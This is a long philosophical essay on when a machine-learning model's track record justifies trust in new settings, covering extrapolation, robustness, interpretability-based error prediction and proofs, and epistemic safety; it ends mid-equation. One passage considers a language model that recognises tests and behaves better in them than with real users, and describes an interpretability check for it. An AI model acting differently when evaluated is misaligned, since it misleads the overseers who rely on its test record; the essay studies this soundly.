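A sceptic can ask how the clinic would find out that the mechanism operates there and that the conditions it depends on hold. The obvious way is to run the model on the clinic's own patients and compare its outputs with their true diagnoses, but the clinic would then know the model's local accuracy without needing the argument.

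The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this difficulty the extrapolator's circle. His book *Across the Boundaries* (2008) is about using results from one population to learn about another, as when researchers test a chemical on rats to find out whether it is dangerous to people. According to *Models and mechanisms*, an article on animal experiments, any account of such inferences must explain how they can be justified when animals and people differ in relevant ways, and how anybody could show that the animal is a suitable model while knowing only a limited amount about people.

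Steel replies that partial information about the target can be enough. Trott's *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* recounts Steel's main example, aflatoxins, which are poisons produced by mould. They cause liver cancer in rats, but researchers did not find that they do so in mice. People exposed to them had more liver cancer, but many of those people also had hepatitis B, which causes it too. A trial on people would have been unethical, so researchers compared how rats, mice and humans process the poison. The first phase was similar in all three. In the second phase, mice detoxified the poison extremely effectively, while rats and humans did not. This suggested that rats were the better model for humans.

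Steel calls this method comparative process tracing. The researcher works out the whole mechanism in the animal, then compares it with the human one only at the stages where the two are likely to differ. Late stages that every effect must pass through are especially informative, because if the poison still produces its characteristic changes there in human cells, any earlier differences between the species have not blocked it.

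Khosrowi notes that another philosopher, Julian Reiss, doubts whether the aflatoxin research escaped the circle. Khosrowi's own objection is that the method relied on data from people already exposed to the poison. Someone planning a new policy has no such data. For example, officials may know that free bed nets reduced malaria in one country and want to predict the effect in another where nobody has distributed any. They can't tell from existing statistics in the second country whether people there would hang the nets over their beds or fish with them. Khosrowi suggests using other evidence, such as asking residents what they would do with a net or testing the nets' insecticide on local mosquitoes.

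A clinic considering a model is also making a prediction, but unlike these officials, it can run the model on its own scans without acting on the outputs. On the first day, it could run 200 scans from machine C through the model and check whether the spot detector responds as it did to A scans, and whether switching the detector off changes the outputs. These checks don't require a diagnosis. The machine's settings give the slice thickness, and local doctors probably know whether healed infections are common. The clinic can therefore collect evidence for both premises about the new setting before it knows whether any output was right.

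This only partly escapes the circle. A check on the spot detector supports a conclusion about the output only if everything that affects the output passes through the detector, and a large network has many parallel paths. And the clinic can check only the conditions that somebody has thought of. Fifty scans with confirmed diagnoses would test all the conditions together, including the unknown ones, and with enough such results the explanation would add no further evidence. Until then, the argument from mechanism is useful only if the internal variables help predict errors, which researchers have begun to test on single inputs.

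### How much change a record can survive

The extrapolation argument relies on two loose notions, the conditions that a mechanism needs and accuracy that stays about the same. Freiesleben and Grote's definition of robustness in *Beyond generalization* (2023) can make both precise. They define robustness as a relation between a target, which should stay stable, and a modifier, which changes. The target is robust to the modifier if it would remain relatively stable under relevant interventions on the modifier. Anyone who claims that a model is robust must therefore specify a domain (the range of changes to the modifier) and a tolerance (how far the target may move). The claim can be true even if nobody carries out the interventions.

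For the lung model, the target is overall accuracy and the modifier is the share s of scans that come from machine B. The accuracy is 98% − 30% × s. A clinic that will tolerate a fall from 95% to 90% can use the model as long as no more than about 27% of its scans come from B. The model is robust only within that domain, so it makes little sense to call it robust without qualification.

Researchers usually investigate robustness by testing a model on varied data, without an explanation of how it works. But they cannot vary everything, and they may overlook a factor that matters. Freiesleben and Grote mention a model that graded eye disease as well as certified specialists during training. In a field study in Thailand, it could not grade many of the images because staff had taken them in poor lighting. An explanation that showed how much the model depended on brightness could have prompted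 researchers to test it on darker images first.

Using a model may also change the conditions it works under. Freiesleben and Grote give the example of a system that estimates how likely loan applicants are to default. It was fair across groups at first, but within months richer applicants had learned to game it, and it was assigning higher interest rates to marginalised groups. The original explanation of the system could still be correct, even though the link between the features it used and defaults had weakened.

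For a language model, one modifier is whether the input comes from a test or from a real user. Grote and colleagues already see a problem in estimating the accuracy of models that have no clear limits on their use. The problem is worse if a model can distinguish tests from real use and behaves better in tests. Suppose it answers 99% of test prompts acceptably. Every case in that record is a test and no future request from a user will be, so the record cannot show how much of the success depends on the model being tested. Similarly, a dataset in which every melanoma photograph carries a label cannot show whether a classifier needs the label. More tests of the same kind would not help. Researchers could instead look for an internal variable that separates test prompts from real requests, suppress it and rerun the tests. If the answers got worse, and suppressing other variables to the same extent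 did not have this effect, that would be evidence that the original record overstated how well the model behaves with users. If the answers stayed the same, the record would be somewhat better evidence about real use, although the model might also represent the difference in variables that the researchers had not found.

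## Predicting a model's errors from its internal mechanism

The clinic with a new scanner would like to know, for each output, whether the model used the same mechanism that produced its past successes. If it did, the extrapolation argument gives the doctor some reason to trust the output; otherwise, the model's track record is poor evidence about that output. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested whether such a check can identify a language model's wrong answers. They mainly used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta released in 2024 and which has about eight billion parameters, a small number by current standards.

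### Locating a variable in the network

In one task, indirect object identification, the model must complete a text with the name that has appeared only once. For "Then, Anna and Ben were working at the school. Anna decided to give a book to", the right answer is "Ben".

Researchers begin with a high-level causal model, a short description of how a system could solve the task using a few variables and how they affect one another. Here it contains a position variable V, which records whether the unrepeated name came first or second. The names in the sentence determine V, and V determines which name to output. For Anna and Ben, V is "second".

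This is only a hypothesis, since none of the network's many numbers is labelled V. Researchers can test it with an interchange intervention. Suppose they also run the network on "Then, Carl and Dora were working at the shop. Dora decided to give a pen to", where V is "first" and the right answer is "Carl". Partway through this run, they replace the numbers they think carry V with the corresponding numbers from the run on Anna and Ben. If those numbers carry only V, the network should now answer "Dora", the second name. If they carry the name itself, it should answer "Ben", and if they are irrelevant, it should still answer "Carl". "Dora" is the wrong answer, so the network is unlikely to give it unless the hypothesis is roughly right.

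V may be spread over many of the network's numbers, so a computer has to search for it. Let r be the list of numbers at some point in the network, and let the rows of a matrix Q be a set of perpendicular directions of length one, so that QᵀQr is the part of r that lies along them. The intervention replaces only that part:

r_new = (I − QᵀQ) r_base + QᵀQ r_source,

where the base sentence is the one about Carl and Dora and the source sentence is the one about Anna and Ben. The computer adjusts Q over thousands of pairs of sentences to make the answers predicted by the high-level model as probable as possible. The share of pairs on which the network then gives the predicted answer is the interchange intervention accuracy. Huang and colleagues located V in 256 directions, around layers 9 to 12 of the network, at the point where it processes the second occurrence of the repeated name.

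A high score is good evidence that V has been found, but it does not show that the rest of the high-level model is right. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) criticises the measure for comparing only final outputs and ignoring the high-level model's variables and the connections between them.

### Counterfactual simulation

Suppose the network now receives a sentence with Chinese names, which it handles less well, and answers with the second name. To estimate whether the answer is right, counterfactual simulation takes four steps:

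1. Record the part of the network's activity that carries V while it processes the new sentence.
2. Choose k other sentences that the network has already answered correctly.
3. Insert the recorded part into the network's run on each of them.
4. Count how often the network now outputs the second name in those sentences. The score is that count divided by k.

If the network computed "second" cleanly, the recorded numbers should have the same effect in almost any sentence, perhaps producing the second name in 19 of 20, for a score of 0.95. If the unfamiliar names disrupted this computation, the numbers may lie between "first" and "second" and produce the second name in only 11 of 20.

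The method estimates P(Y | V), the probability of output Y given V alone, by averaging P(Y | V, B) over many values of B, where B is the rest of the network's activity. A network's answer can depend partly on features of the sentence that are irrelevant to the task. Averaging over other sentences removes the influence of those features and leaves V's contribution.

Huang and colleagues compared counterfactual simulation with two older methods, confidence scores and correctness probes. A confidence score is based on the probability that the network assigns to the words of its answer. A correctness probe is a simple classifier that other researchers usually train on the network's activity at the last word of the prompt, using examples of right and wrong answers, without examining what that activity does. Counterfactual simulation needs no examples of wrong answers, which helps when errors are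 rare, but it requires k extra runs of the network for every answer it assesses.

### How well it predicted errors

The network had five tasks: to find the unrepeated name, judge whether a price lay within a range, name the country a city is in, answer multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark, and obey an instruction to pretend not to know the Harry Potter books. For each task, the researchers used one familiar kind of prompt and two altered kinds, making ten altered settings in all. They chose alterations, such as spelling mistakes or a different currency symbol, that made the network less accurate but left the task unchanged. They located the variables using only the familiar prompts.

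They measured each method by its AUC-ROC, the area under the curve also used in the studies of "criminal" faces and chest X-rays. Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half, so guessing gives an AUC-ROC of 0.5.

Counterfactual simulation did best in eight of the ten shifted settings, and its average AUC-ROC was 13.84% above earlier baselines. The table shows seven of the ten settings and, for each, includes only the best of several versions of the confidence score.

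| Change to the prompts | Confidence score | Probe at last word | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices: different currency symbol | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Unrepeated name: Chinese names | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Cities: template in another language | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.939 |
| Cities: different examples in the prompt | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| MMLU: distracting extra option | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
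| Harry Potter: longer passages | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.860 |
| Harry Potter: reworded prompt | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

The gap is most striking for Chinese names, with which the network's accuracy on the task fell from 98% to 83%. Suppose that, for each method, the scores of right and wrong answers form bell curves of equal width, and that someone flags every answer scoring below the midpoint between the two peaks. A flag from the confidence score (AUC-ROC 0.767) would then have a likelihood ratio of about 2.3 to 1 in favour of error, raising the probability of error from 17% to about 32%. A flag from counterfactual simulation (AUC-ROC 0.997) would have a ratio of about 37 to 1, raising the probability to about 88%.

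The probe scored 0.822 on the familiar version of the same task, but 0.444, slightly worse than guessing, when the researchers rephrased the prompt. It had apparently learned a shortcut of its own. Access to a network's internals is therefore not enough to predict its errors, because the result also depends on which internal features one looks at.

Further results from the cities task fit the earlier argument about screening off. Each prompt began with two examples of cities and their countries. When both examples came from Vietnam, the network was right 89% of the time, and confidence scores and counterfactual simulation predicted its errors equally well (0.933 and 0.932). When both came from Suriname, the network was right only 72% of the time. Confidence scores then predicted its errors less well (0.739), while counterfactual simulation did about as well as before (0.931). Knowing the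 mechanism therefore gave much better predictions than the network's own confidence, but only in less familiar conditions.

### What the forecasts depend on

The method had no advantage over confidence scores on familiar MMLU questions (0.785 against 0.810). MMLU questions cover 57 subjects, including abstract algebra and international law, and have little in common besides their multiple-choice format. The high-level model describes how the network selects an option, but not how it works out which option is right. Huang and colleagues think this incomplete understanding probably explains the result. They still see some value in partial understanding, because the method beat confidence scores on MMLU after they added a distracting option.

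Counterfactual simulation also lost to confidence scores on one version of the Harry Potter task. The network was told to pretend that it did not know the books and then asked which book a passage came from. When the passages were lengthened from 10–64 words to 128, the best confidence score reached 0.931, compared with 0.860 for counterfactual simulation. In this task and in MMLU, the relevant variable was at the last word of the prompt, where the older probe was already placed. A probe that used the variable therefore did about as well as one that ignored the mechanism, so these two tasks provide little evidence that knowing the mechanism helps in choosing where to put a probe.

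The best results came from a task where the forecast is unnecessary, because the high-level model already gives the right answer. For the sentence about Anna and Ben, it gives "Ben", which anyone can compare with the network's answer. The same is true of the price task. Forecasts are useful when the right answer is unknown, as it is for the dermatologist. The city and MMLU questions resemble that situation more closely, and on them the advantage over the better of the two older methods was smaller, between 0.03 and 0.08 in the settings in the table.

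Using the network's own answer to work out V creates another problem. If the network clearly computes "first" when it should have computed "second", the recorded numbers will produce the first name in sentence after sentence, so the score will be high even though the answer is wrong. Counterfactual simulation is good at detecting a mechanism that has broken down, but it can miss one that consistently computes the wrong result.

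For the same reason, these experiments support only part of the extrapolation argument. They test whether a mechanism still operates in unfamiliar conditions but, by design, not whether it still leads to right answers when the world has changed, because an extra spelling mistake does not change which name is repeated. The lung model's spot detector, for example, could work exactly as before and still mistake a healed infection for a tumour.

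Someone must also find the mechanism before it can be used to predict errors. Huang and colleagues took their high-level models from earlier research, though they suggest that automated tools could propose such models in future. Their search for V assumes that the network represents it along straight directions, which is not always true. Even some correctly located variables, in early layers, passed the interchange test but predicted errors poorly, probably because the network computes them easily whether or not its final answer is right. Such a variable is part of a correct explanation, but its likelihood ratio is close to 1, so it gives almost no evidence about whether a particular output is right.

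The evidence from larger networks is limited. On the cities task with familiar prompts, counterfactual simulation scored 0.877 for a 13-billion-parameter network, against 0.649 for the best confidence score. The researchers did not run it on a 70-billion-parameter network because of the computation required. Confidence scores reached 0.898 for the larger network, so it is unclear how much counterfactual simulation could have improved on them.

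### Later attempts at prediction

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) found that useful predictors of a model's behaviour need not cause it. If the features that best predict errors do cause the network's answers, though, a doctor has a reason to want a mechanistic explanation and not just a list of correlations.

Researchers trained 270 small networks to classify strings of parentheses as properly nested or not. Every training string was either properly nested, like "(())", or had unequal numbers of opening and closing marks, so a network could get them all right by checking the nesting or just by counting each kind of mark. The researchers then tested the networks on strings such as ")(", which has equal numbers but isn't properly nested. All the networks had reached at least 99% accuracy on strings like those in training, but they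 gave different answers on the new ones.

An attention head is a component that controls which earlier symbols a network draws on. In some networks, some heads separated the symbols that break the nesting rule from those that do not. Networks whose heads did this on familiar strings were more likely to follow the rule on unfamiliar ones. The researchers then forced all the heads to spread their attention evenly. With one type of head, this made the network worse at following the rule, as expected if the head helped to implement it. With the other type, the network got better, which suggests that those heads interfered with the rule even though their presence was a sign that the network followed it.

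A reliabilist can easily accept this result, since an internal pattern, like a barometer reading, can be good evidence of something it does not cause. But Li and colleagues could learn which patterns went with which rule because they had hundreds of networks and knew how each behaved on the new strings. A hospital with only one classifier would need some other reason to think that the pattern was good evidence, and knowing how the classifier works could provide one.

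The results are also a reason for caution about switching mechanisms off. Spreading the attention evenly lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average but had large effects on unfamiliar ones, and the two effects were weakly correlated (0.24). A quarter of the heads of the second type also behaved differently on the unfamiliar strings. If a network has backup mechanisms, switching off one mechanism might do little harm on scans from the original clinics, even though the network depends on that mechanism for unusual scans from a new clinic.

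Researchers can also misidentify what a variable represents. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, imagine a translation system whose training data mention only male doctors. A neuron that responds whenever a doctor appears could represent "doctor" or "male", and researchers could not tell which from those data. The two readings lead to different predictions about how the system will translate sentences about other men or about female doctors. The paper also cites a real case, in which a feature that researchers had linked to refusing requests in chat conversations did not generalise to ordinary web text.

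*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) proposes a harder test, a competition based on olympiad-level mathematics. Entrants receive a problem that a language model has solved and must use the model's behaviour and internal activity to predict whether it will also solve altered versions, for example with different numbers. The organisers tried two simple methods on an eight-billion-parameter model. A probe of its internal activity was right 58% of the time and a classifier based on its uncertainty 69%, where guessing would be right half the time. With a margin of 7.5 points, the probe was barely better than guessing. Neither method uses an identified mechanism, so these results provide little evidence about counterfactual simulation, which would first need a high-level model of how a network solves olympiad problems.

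### Turning an explanation into a proof

All these forecasts are statistical, and any of them can be wrong about the next answer. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used explanations to prove a lower bound on a network's accuracy.

The networks receive four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. The theorem concerns accuracy over all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible sequences, each counted equally. A proof consists of a program C, which computes a number from a network's settings, and a mathematical argument that this number never exceeds the network's true accuracy, for any network with this design. Running C on a particular network gives its bound b. The length of the proof is roughly the amount of arithmetic C performs.

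The simplest program runs the network on every sequence and counts the right answers. This gives the exact accuracy without any understanding of the network, but it quickly becomes impossible as networks get larger. A shorter proof has to cover many sequences at once, which requires using facts about how the network works.

Gross and colleagues trained 151 such networks, whose average accuracy was 99.92%, and found that they all worked in much the same way. A network attends more to larger numbers and copies the numbers it attends to into its output. Its attention grows by a factor of about 3.4 each time a number increases by one, so 40 receives over 200,000 times as much attention as 30 but only 3.4 times as much as 39. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

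One proof uses the network's basic structure and the fact that the order of the numbers is unimportant. In the sequence 17, 40, 5, 22, the largest number is 40 and the last is 22. Simpler versions of this sequence keep those two numbers in their roles and use at most one of the others, as in 17, 40, 17, 22 and 5, 40, 5, 22. The researchers proved that if the network is right about all the simpler versions, it must also be right about the original. The program therefore has to check only the simpler sequences. Their number grows with the cube of the range of numbers instead of its fourth power, so the table calls this the cubic proof. Even shorter proofs also rely on how the network's attention to a number grows with the number's size.

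| Proof | Arithmetic operations (approximate) | Average proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.31% |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic with the cheapest treatment of attention | 2²¹ (2 million) | 31.6% |
| Sub-cubic without the "mean+diff" method | 2²¹ (2 million) | 34.9% |

The cubic proof needs about four million times less arithmetic than running every sequence, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. Proofs that use even less arithmetic guarantee much lower accuracy. The networks themselves are equally accurate in every row, and only the guaranteed accuracy differs.

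A proof must assume the worst about whatever it does not explain. Suppose one part of a network adds y to the score of the right answer and another part subtracts y, where y lies between 0 and 10. The two always cancel. But a program that bounds each part separately must allow for the first part adding 0 while the second subtracts 10, even though y cannot be both 0 and 10. The "mean+diff" method avoids much of this loss of precision by moving what the parts have in common into a single calculation. It raised the proven accuracy from 34.9% to 70.2% with about the same amount of arithmetic.

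This makes the bound a measure of how good an explanation is. If researchers misunderstand part of a network, the assumption they build into the program will fit the settings badly, and the bound will be low but still true. Gross and colleagues compared proofs of the same kind and got tighter bounds for networks whose attention was closer to the simplified account. A misleading heat map, by contrast, can look as convincing as an accurate one. The proof also eases Durán and Jongsma's worry that explaining one opaque procedure requires trusting another, because someone who doubts the researchers' interpretation can check the argument and the arithmetic without relying on it.

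### Why small errors compound

Proofs of this kind have not reached networks of practical size, mainly because small unexplained errors add up. In the networks that find the largest number, attention depends on a product of several matrices. The main component of this product is about 620 times larger than the next, so replacing the product with that component causes only a small error. But multiplying the matrices together takes arithmetic that the shortest proofs are meant to avoid. When the researchers instead simplified each matrix separately, each left a small remainder. They could not explain how the remainders combine, so the proof had to assume the most damaging combination. The resulting bound on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the true error, which made the bound on accuracy worthless.

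Depth makes this worse. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) describes how errors pass from one layer of a network to the next. If εₗ is the largest possible error after layer l, then

εₗ ≤ Kₗ εₗ₋₁ + nₗ,

where Kₗ is the most that layer l can magnify an existing error and nₗ is the new error it introduces. Suppose that every layer can at most double an error and adds 0.01 of its own. After ten layers the bound is 0.01 × (2¹⁰ − 1), or about 10, which is a thousand times the error from one layer. In a real network many of the errors may cancel, but a proof can use that fact only if it contains a reason why they cancel. Gross and colleagues suspect that often there is no short reason that people could understand. They suggest that researchers might settle for guarantees about typical errors instead of the worst possible ones.

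Later work has extended the method to other small networks. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied networks that add two numbers and keep the remainder after dividing by 59. Earlier researchers could describe one layer of these networks only by running it on all the inputs. Yip and colleagues found that the layer approximates the area under a curve, with each neuron contributing a thin rectangle. This let them bound the layer's error without trying every input, in time proportional to the layer's number of parameters.

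A proof can also help to settle a disagreement between explanations. Two groups of researchers had published incompatible accounts of networks that perform certain algebraic operations, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) recount in *Evaluating Explanations*. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) offered a third account, and used it and earlier accounts to prove bounds on the networks' accuracy. For a substantial fraction of the networks, the new account's bounds were close to the true accuracy, which is strong evidence for it in those cases.

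The results for language models are much weaker. A crosscoder is a tool that describes a network's activity at several layers using one shared set of features. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* shows how to construct a proof from a crosscoder automatically, so that researchers would not have to write a new one for each network. In experiments on a 33-million-parameter network that writes simple stories, this method produced a meaningful bound for individual layers of one type, but the error terms were too large to produce one for the whole network. Huang and colleagues studied a network more than 200 times larger. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe scaling these proofs to much larger networks as an open problem.

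### Forecasts and proofs as evidence

A proof removes the risk of bad luck in the choice of test cases, but for average accuracy this advantage over testing is small in practice. Suppose a network that finds the largest number in a sequence is tested on 1,000 random sequences and gets them all right. A network that was only 99% accurate would do this about once in 23,000 attempts. The test takes far less effort than understanding the network, and it supports a higher figure than the 95.31% average accuracy that the cubic proof establishes.

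Unlike a random test, the cubic proof shows that the network is right about each particular sequence whose simpler versions all pass, including sequences that nobody has ever run. A user could be as confident in those outputs as she is in the proof. Counterfactual simulation also concerns individual outputs, but it can only show that an error is more or less likely. But the proof's bound of 95.31% leaves about 790,000 sequences without a guarantee, and the most important errors could be among them.

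The two methods also require different knowledge of the task. To prove that a network is accurate, researchers need an exact definition of a right answer and of the inputs they care about. Both are easy to define when the task is to find the largest of four numbers. But nobody can write down a rule that determines from a photograph's pixels whether a mole is a melanoma, or list the photographs that next year's patients will produce. A hospital could prove the classifier's accuracy only on a fixed collection of photographs with known diagnoses, and it could measure that accuracy by running the classifier. It could instead try to prove a narrower property, such as that adding a printed label to any photograph cannot change the output. That proof would rule out one shortcut, but it would not establish that the classifier recognises melanoma.

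## Explanation and beliefs that could easily have been wrong

If researchers proved that adding a printed label to a photograph could never change the classifier's output, the dermatologist would learn how it behaves on photographs that nobody will ever take. Vandenburgh thinks that people should care about such hypothetical cases even if a model is right about almost all the real ones. His argument has four premises:

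1. A model is trustworthy only if its users are in a position to know that its outputs are correct.
2. A person knows something only if her belief is safe, meaning that it could not easily have been false.
3. A reliable model can produce outputs that are true but unsafe.
4. Explanations, and tests on altered inputs, help to show whether outputs are safe.

He concludes that reliability is not enough for trust, and that explanations can matter even when they give no information about reliability. He uses "trusting a model" to mean treating its output as sufficient for belief, without looking for further evidence.

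### Safety and average accuracy

A possible case is close if it differs only slightly from the actual case. A person's belief is safe if it is true in every close case in which she holds it on the same basis. The actual case itself counts as close, so a safe belief has to be true. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge*, the philosophers Timothy Williamson and Ernest Sosa allow no false beliefs in close cases, while Duncan Pritchard allows a few, as long as those cases are not very close.

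Safety is a property of individual beliefs, so a classifier's accuracy, which is an average over many outputs, does not measure it. Suppose a nurse photographs 100 moles, crops each picture by hand, and runs a classifier that is right about 95 of them. For 30 of those 95, a slightly different crop would have reversed the output and made it wrong, since cropping does not change the diagnosis. A second classifier might be right about the same 95 moles however she cropped the pictures. Both classifiers are 95% accurate, but the first was right about 30 of the moles only because of where the nurse happened to crop.

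Whether those 30 beliefs are unsafe depends on which false beliefs the definition counts. If a different crop had changed "melanoma" to "benign", the dermatologist would have falsely believed that the mole was benign, which is a different belief from the one she actually holds. Vandenburgh considers only similar cases in which the model gives the same output, so by his definition her actual belief could still be safe. Some of Williamson's formulations count a belief as unsafe if the same method could easily have led to any false belief. By that broader definition, all 30 beliefs are unsafe. It suits the dermatologist better, because she also wants to know if she nearly missed a cancer.

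### The stopped clock and the Blue Bus

Vandenburgh uses two comparisons to support the claim that reliable models can fail to give knowledge. In a case from Bertrand Russell, someone looks at a stopped clock that shows 8:14 when the time happens to be 8:14. Her belief is true, and justified because clocks are usually right, but she does not know the time. If she had looked a minute later, she would have formed the same belief and been wrong. Similarly, one of the Covid-19 networks that used the space above patients' shoulders could be right about a patient partly because of how he happened to stand.

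Vandenburgh points out that this comparison is imperfect. Reading a clock is a good method, and the person was unlucky to find a broken one. With the network, the method itself depends on luck.

He therefore suggests that some models are more like the evidence in the Blue Bus case. In that case, a bus has caused a crash, and the only evidence about who is responsible is that the Blue Bus Company runs 80% of the city's buses. The company is probably responsible, but nobody could know this from the 80% figure, because the figure does not bear directly on this crash. A model's accuracy can also come from background statistics. If 2% of patients have a disease, a model that always outputs "healthy" is right 98% of the time without using any information about the patient.

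This comparison has limits too. Vandenburgh applies it only to "at least some cases", and grants that training a model for accuracy may sometimes lead it to use the right features. In *A Causal Safety Criterion for Knowledge*, Vandenburgh holds that in the bus case, testimony from an eyewitness who is right about 80% of the time can provide knowledge because the crash causes the testimony, while the count of buses cannot. A classifier that responds to the border of a mole seems closer to the eyewitness than to the count of buses. An explanation could help show which comparison suits a particular model.

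### Whether trust requires knowledge

Vandenburgh relies on the view that people should believe something only if they know it. This would explain why investigators in the Blue Bus case should keep looking for witnesses instead of blaming the company. He adds that nobody should trust someone who says what they know 90% of the time and makes things up the other 10%.

These examples show that a high success rate is sometimes not enough, but they don't show that knowledge is what's missing. The investigators have an obvious reason to continue, since a witness might be easy to find and one bus in five belongs to someone else. If the company ran 99.99% of the buses and there were no witnesses, it would be less clear that they should continue. The dermatologist can often act without knowing whether the patient has melanoma. A 73% chance is a good reason to order a biopsy, whether or not she believes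 the patient has it. Vandenburgh could reply that she is then not trusting the classifier in his sense. That is true, but it means doctors can use a model sensibly without meeting his standard.

He also accepts that a reliable model can justify its users' beliefs, so he disagrees with reliabilists about whether a justified belief is good enough to end an inquiry. Someone who wants to know only whether the dermatologist's belief is justified can accept all his examples and remain a reliabilist.

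*Beware of Safety* challenges the value of safety more directly. It argues that having a safely true belief serves no recognisable epistemic interest, and that philosophers have confused this with being safe from error, which people do care about. The cropping example makes the objection plausible. The outputs for the 30 patients were correct, and learning that a different crop would have changed those outputs does not make them less correct. But the dermatologist does not yet know which outputs are correct, and she will see more patients. The discovery is a warning about errors she may be making or may make later, and a reliabilist cares about those too.

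### Vandenburgh's doubts about safety

The claim that knowledge requires safety is also disputed, and Vandenburgh himself rejects its usual form. He describes a case adapted from Comesaña. Andy is planning a party at his house and will move it if he hears that John is coming. Judy tells John where the party is, but John introduced himself as Jack, so Andy never hears that John is coming. John seems to know where the party will be. But he could easily have given his real name, and then his belief would have been false.

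A belief can also be safe without being knowledge. Suppose someone reads the right temperature from a broken thermometer, and a hidden helper always adjusts the temperature to match the reading. The belief could not easily have been false, but the reading has no proper connection with the temperature. The Blue Bus belief can be safe too, for example if no other company runs buses near the crash.

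Vandenburgh replaces ordinary safety with causal safety, which concerns the causal link between the evidence and the fact. Roughly, a belief is causally safe if it is true in every possible case that fits the evidence, leaving out cases where the link breaks down in a way that did not actually happen and is not reasonably likely. Causal safety gives explanation a clearer role, because researchers need to know what produced an output to judge whether it has the right connection with the disease. But it weakens his argument about machine learning, because most of that argument uses ordinary safety.

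### What makes a case nearby

Vandenburgh gives two reasons not to measure the distance between cases for an image classifier by comparing pixels. If a patient had stood a few centimetres to the left, very little about the world would have been different, but most of the pixels in the X-ray might have changed. Conversely, a hacker could replace a healthy patient's X-ray with an exact copy of one from a patient with Covid-19. The two images would be identical, but a great deal would have to change for such an attack to happen.

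Hornischer (2026), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, proves that a fixed distance causes another problem. Suppose a classifier must never label one picture "melanoma" and another within distance ε something else. Suppose also that a photograph it labels "melanoma" can be turned into a photograph of a benign mole in steps smaller than ε, with every picture along the way realistic. The classifier must label the second picture "melanoma" because it is so close to the first, then the third, and so on to the benign mole. If such a series connects every pair of realistic photographs, a classifier can meet the requirement only by labelling all of them "melanoma" or none of them. Hornischer also proves a more general result that does not need the series of pictures. He thinks the requirement becomes too weak if the distance can vary between inputs, and considers a probabilistic version of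 the requirement a promising start.

Hornischer compares his requirement with safety, but safety concerns whether beliefs are true in similar cases, not whether outputs stay the same. If the right answer changes somewhere along the series and the classifier's output changes at exactly that point, the classifier makes no errors and its outputs can all be safe. A changed output reveals an error only if the right answer has not changed, as with cropping.

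Vandenburgh proposes that a possibility is nearby if it is likely enough given the model's output. For example, a model might distinguish Covid-19 from healthy lungs but always mistake SARS for Covid-19. At a hospital with one SARS patient for every 100 Covid-19 patients, about 1% of its "Covid" outputs are for SARS patients. At a hospital with 40 for every 100, about 29% are. If the threshold is 5%, SARS is a nearby possibility only at the second hospital, so every "Covid" output there is unsafe, even for patients who do have Covid-19.

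The proposal also handles deliberate attacks sensibly. Researchers have changed some classifiers' outputs by altering a single pixel, but people can be fooled too, for instance by a mule painted to look like a zebra. Vandenburgh thinks the possibility of such deception prevents knowledge only where someone is likely enough to carry it out.

### Reliability over a wider range

A reliabilist can reply that safety is just reliability measured over more cases. A model that identifies gulls by the water behind them may do well in the wild, where gulls are usually near water. Vandenburgh says reliability alone does not capture what is wrong with this model, because the problem appears only if someone imagines a warbler in front of the same water. This is a good objection to a reliabilist who counts only past successes. But Durán treats reliability as a propensity, and Buijsman measures it over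 inputs similar to the actual one, so either account could include the warbler case.

The two standards still differ in how many errors they allow. Suppose the nurse is equally likely to crop each picture in any of ten ways. With every crop, the first classifier is right about the same 65 moles and wrong about the same five. For each of the other 30, it is right with nine crops and wrong with one. Its average accuracy over all the pictures and crops is (65 × 100% + 30 × 90% + 5 × 0%) / 100, or 92%. A reliabilist could call it reliable over this wider range, and 90% reliable about each of the 30 moles. But if all ten crops count as close, the beliefs about those 30 moles are still unsafe by Williamson's broader definition, which allows no errors in close cases.

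The stricter standard is difficult to apply to models because tests can show that errors are rare but can seldom show that there are none. If researchers alter a photograph at random 100 times and the model makes no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%. This is one reason to ask, as Grote and colleagues do, how far conditions such as safety are compatible with good statistical practice.

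Ignoring any possibility whose probability is below a threshold avoids this problem but creates another. In Vandenburgh's example, 50 people have promised to come to a party, and each has a 10% chance of staying away. If 10% is low enough to ignore, the belief that all 50 will come can be causally safe. But if the guests decide independently, the probability that all 50 will come is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. A classifier with many separate, rare causes of error could likewise produce outputs that count as safe but are often wrong. The dermatologist needs a measure that combines these chances of error, as reliability does.

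The reliabilist's reply therefore largely succeeds. In its testable form, safety is very high reliability over a small group of cases centred on the actual one. It also shares reliabilism's generality problem, because someone has to decide which beliefs count as formed in the same way. Williamson acknowledges this, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Vandenburgh's argument still gives reliabilists a good reason to include cases that have never occurred.

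### Altering the inputs directly

The nurse can discover the problem with cropping without an explanation, by cropping each picture in ten ways and running the classifier on every crop. She does not need biopsies either, because if two crops of the same mole get different outputs, one of the outputs must be wrong. She can also reduce the problem by using the output that most of the crops receive. In the example, this majority output would be right for all 95 moles, however she had cropped the original picture.

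Direct tests can also correct an explanation that raises a false alarm. Vandenburgh imagines a model that has to determine whether x is 0 or 1, and also receives an irrelevant number y, which is 0 or 1 too. It calculates

z = x + 0.3xy

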